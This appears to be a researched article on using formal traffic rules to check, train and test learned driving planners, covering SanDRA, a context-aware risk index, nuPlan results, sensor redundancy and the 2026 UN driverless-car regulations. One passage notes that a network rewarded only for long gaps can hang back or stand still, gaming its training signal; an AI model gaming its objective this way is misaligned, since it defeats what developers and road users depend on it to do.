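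SanDRA translates each pair into temporal logic, adds formalised traffic rules and tests the result with reachability analysis, which calculates every state the car could reach while obeying the formula and avoiding the predicted positions of other road users. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s, can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s², and a person is standing in the road 14 metres ahead. After one second the car could be 11 to 16 metres further on, and the positions short of 14 metres are still safe. But the car needs 14.06 metres to stop even at full braking, so by the end of the next second no safe positions remain and the car cannot avoid a collision by staying in its lane. SanDRA then rejects the pair and tries the next one, which might combine braking with a lane change.

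SanDRA accepts the first pair whose set never becomes empty, and can pass that set to an ordinary planner to search for a trajectory. Computing the exact set is generally infeasible, so SanDRA computes a slightly larger one. If the larger set is empty, no safe trajectory exists, as long as the predictions are right. If it isn't empty, a safe trajectory probably exists, but the planner still has to find it.

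The car switches to a fail-safe trajectory when no pair passes, or when the language model answers too late or loses its connection to the cloud. The main attraction of this design is that safety does not depend on the model's reliability.

The researchers tested SanDRA in simulation, including dense traffic, and report that it provides provably safe manoeuvres that are also legal where possible. SanDRA takes the predicted positions of other road users as given, and the researchers acknowledge that the safety guarantee is only as good as those predictions. They tested it with both a single most likely future for each road user and a set of possible futures. Using a set makes the guarantee stronger but leaves the car less room, so SanDRA will reject more manoeuvres that would have been safe.

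### Does it reduce crashes?

The Context-aware Risk Index, described in Tian and Shi's *Context-aware Risk Assessment and Its Application in Autonomous Driving* (2025), adjusts the network's control commands instead of accepting or rejecting them. It divides the area around the car by direction, within a safety envelope based on RSS, and calculates a risk for each direction from the positions and movements of nearby objects. It then combines these risks to determine the adjustment.

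In tests on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 dangerous scenarios in a driving simulator, an end-to-end model called Transfuser++ did the driving. With the index running, vehicle collisions per failed route fell by 19% (p = 0.003) and collisions per kilometre by 20% (p = 0.004). The calculation takes 3.6 milliseconds per decision, a small part of even a 100-millisecond planning cycle.

Collisions per failed route can fall simply because more routes fail. If 100 routes failed with 60 collisions without the index, and 120 failed with 58 collisions with it, the rate would drop by 19% even though the car crashed almost as often and failed more routes. That explanation is unlikely here, because collisions per kilometre fell by about as much and the driving score rose by 17%. The driving score starts from the share of the route completed and subtracts for infractions, so a car that avoided crashes by not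 moving would score badly. The index therefore doesn't seem to have improved safety by reducing progress. However, the score doesn't measure comfort, so a car that brakes harder and more often could still score higher.

A one-fifth reduction in collisions is modest for a method based on RSS, but the RSS proof does not cover a network that works from imperfect sensor data.

Comparisons of whole planners have produced larger differences, though not always in the same direction. A group in Tübingen won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, in which planners drove through simulated versions of recorded traffic. Their rule-based planner uses simple handwritten rules to generate 15 trajectories, simulates each one, scores it on criteria such as collisions, progress and comfort, and picks the best. It scored about 93 out of 100 on their benchmark, while the best learned planner in their comparison scored about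 73. They also built a hybrid in which a neural network adjusted the later part of the path. This brought the path closer to the human driver's but left the driving score unchanged.

Newer learned planners have since closed most of that lead on their own, and some pull ahead when a rule-based scorer chooses or refines their proposals. Hybrids therefore now look strongest, at least in simulation. The network is better at generating trajectories, and the rules help by choosing among them. However, the nuPlan simulation gives every planner a list of the surrounding objects and their positions, which a filter cannot produce for itself.

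### When the filter sees what the network sees

Suppose the cameras fail to detect a stationary lorry and the network proposes to drive on at 20 m/s. If the filter takes its list of objects from the same cameras, it finds no vehicle ahead, calculates a large safety margin and accepts the trajectory. The car hits the lorry even though the filter's calculation was correct for the inputs it had. Such a filter protects against planning errors but not perception errors, and with an end-to-end network it may be hard to tell which caused a given mistake.

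A second system with its own sensors can catch objects that the first one misses. Suppose the cameras miss one relevant object in 10,000 and a second system using radar misses one in 1,000. If the misses are unrelated, both systems miss the same object once in ten million. But some circumstances cause both to fail, such as an odd-shaped obstacle in heavy spray. If a tenth of the cameras' misses happen in circumstances where the radar also fails, the combined rate is one in 100,000, which is a hundred times higher than if the misses were unrelated but still ten times lower than with cameras alone.

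Mobileye's design for driverless cars uses one perception system built on cameras and another built on radar and lidar. A filter that brakes when either system reports an obstacle causes more false alarms, because it reacts to false detections from both.

The Uber crash in Tempe suggests what a separate system could do. The test car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber had switched off while its software was driving. The NTSB's report includes Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with that braking system working. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, but it is plausible because the braking system did not depend on Uber's software to classify her.

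A filter with separate sensors still needs context, such as where the give-way lines are. It can look these up in a detailed map, but one selling point of end-to-end systems is that they can work without one. Without the map, the system has to read signs and markings from the camera images, and if the filter uses the network's own reading of them, it will also share the network's mistakes about which rules apply.

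### Rules in training and testing

Rules can also be used in training the network, most simply to label examples. To fine-tune its language model, SanDRA picks a random vehicle from recorded traffic, finds the pair of manoeuvres whose formulas its movement satisfies, and uses that pair as the correct answer for the scene. This takes little effort, but the label records what the driver did, whether or not it was wise. When a training example needs a longer list, SanDRA fills the remaining places with other feasible pairs chosen at random. The model therefore learns little about which manoeuvre is second best, which the car needs to know when the filter rejects its first choice.

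Another way is to train the network directly to increase its robustness, the margin by which it obeys a rule. Training this way is awkward because only the worst moment affects that margin. For the series of gaps used earlier, with margins of +6, +3, −1, −4, −2 and +2 metres, only the −4 would affect training, and the breaches on either side of it would have no effect.

Halder and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to replace the minimum with a smooth approximation. A common approximation adds up e^(−margin) for all the readings and takes minus the logarithm of the total. For margins of −4, −2 and −1, it gives −4.17 instead of −4, and assigns 84% of the correction to the worst reading, 11% to the −2 and 4% to the −1. However, six readings that all pass by 0.1 metres get a smooth score of −1.69, so training would treat a compliant drive as a violation. A sharper approximation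 reduces this error but brings back the original problem of concentrating the correction on the worst reading.

A network can also satisfy its training signal in unintended ways. If it is rewarded only for long gaps, it can hang far back or stand still. Even a well-trained network comes with no formal guarantee, a limitation Halder and colleagues note for learning-based planners in general. Developers who train a network on a rule therefore still have reason to check that the car follows it while driving.

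The same rules can then score the resulting driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* describes a Chinese test method that divides driving into 12 core tasks with 398 evaluation criteria and applies them in simulation, on closed sites and on real roads. The European Commission has examined simpler scores, such as distance to the vehicle ahead, on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from the SHRP 2 recordings. GlobalAutoRegs reports an area under the curve of 0.883 for distance and 0.832 for time-to-collision in telling crashes from normal driving. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, the distance score would rate the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time. The score is useful for comparing fleets but would make a poor alarm, because crashes are so rare compared with normal driving.

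If a developer uses the same rule set for training, filtering and testing, an omission in the rules affects all three. For example, if the rules omit stopped school buses, the network gets no penalty for passing them, the filter does not block the manoeuvre, and the test does not count it as an error. At least the test criteria should come from someone other than the developer.

### What the 2026 UN regulations require

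On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for self-driving cars. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, explain why there are two texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places where a regulator approves vehicles before sale, such as the European Union and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries including the United States, Canada and China, each of which must turn it into national law before it becomes binding.

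The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July, and they have six months to object. It will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that the rules were expected to take effect sooner, in about a month.

The regulations require a car to drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". Regulation 157 on lane-keeping specified that driver's reaction time and braking rate, but the new rules leave manufacturers to interpret the standard. Under proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a manufacturer may use a model of a reference driver, a behaviour-based approach, or both, and must explain the choice. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in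 the United States, objected to the draft because it defines no baseline. The objection has some force, because the simulated driver of Regulation 157 and the fuzzy model, both meant to represent careful driving, start braking at very different distances in the cut-in compared earlier.

The draft that NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) opened to the public in January required that the system "shall comply with traffic rules", as the relevant law applies where it operates. The Alliance accepted this as a design goal but not as an enforceable standard. It argued that traffic laws often call for judgement, and that there is no practical way to regulate different software versions in every jurisdiction.

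The argument about judgement is stronger. German researchers ran into the same difficulty when they had to invent a three-second limit for cut-ins and a one-metre limit for stop signs. The argument about software versions is weaker because a system can store local rules as data, as in the Darmstadt lane maps and the derived rules for robotaxi areas, and because human drivers who cross a state line also have to follow the law on the other side. The adopted framework still requires compliance with traffic laws, according to Sandhu and colleagues.

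The draft also said that the car's driving "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance called this absolute and unachievable, citing hidden road users and stopping distances. Whether it is achievable depends largely on what counts as causing a collision. RSS has a similar guarantee, which still allows for another driver hitting the car from the side. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* would stop treating a collision as an example of failure to meet the requirements, since the car does not cause every collision and some are unavoidable.

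The draft would have the car stay where it is after a collision unless a road safety agent directs it to move. That rule would have stopped the Cruise car in San Francisco from moving after its collision, even though its software misjudged the type of impact. The Alliance pointed out that help takes a long time to arrive in many places, so some cars would block a lane for longer than necessary.

An over-cautious filter could also cause a car to violate a ban on unreasonably disrupting traffic. A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) clarifies that the ban permits normal interaction, such as joining from a slip road or slowing for traffic lights, even when other drivers have to adjust their speed. Stopping in its lane whenever the filter rejected a plan would be much harder to defend.

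None of these clauses has a single pass-or-fail test. Japan's representative told the forum that the regulations rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. A rule filter can be part of that argument for a learned system if the manufacturer shows what the filter covers and how it behaves when the sensors are wrong.

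Rule checks can also be used for monitoring. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers report systematic or repeated deviations from the driving requirements, and a rule monitor can log these even when no crash occurs. Manufacturers would still have to decide how large a deviation counts as a breach, and how many breaches count as systematic or repeated. The framework also assumes that cars do not learn while they drive, so logs from all cars running the same software version describe the same driving system.
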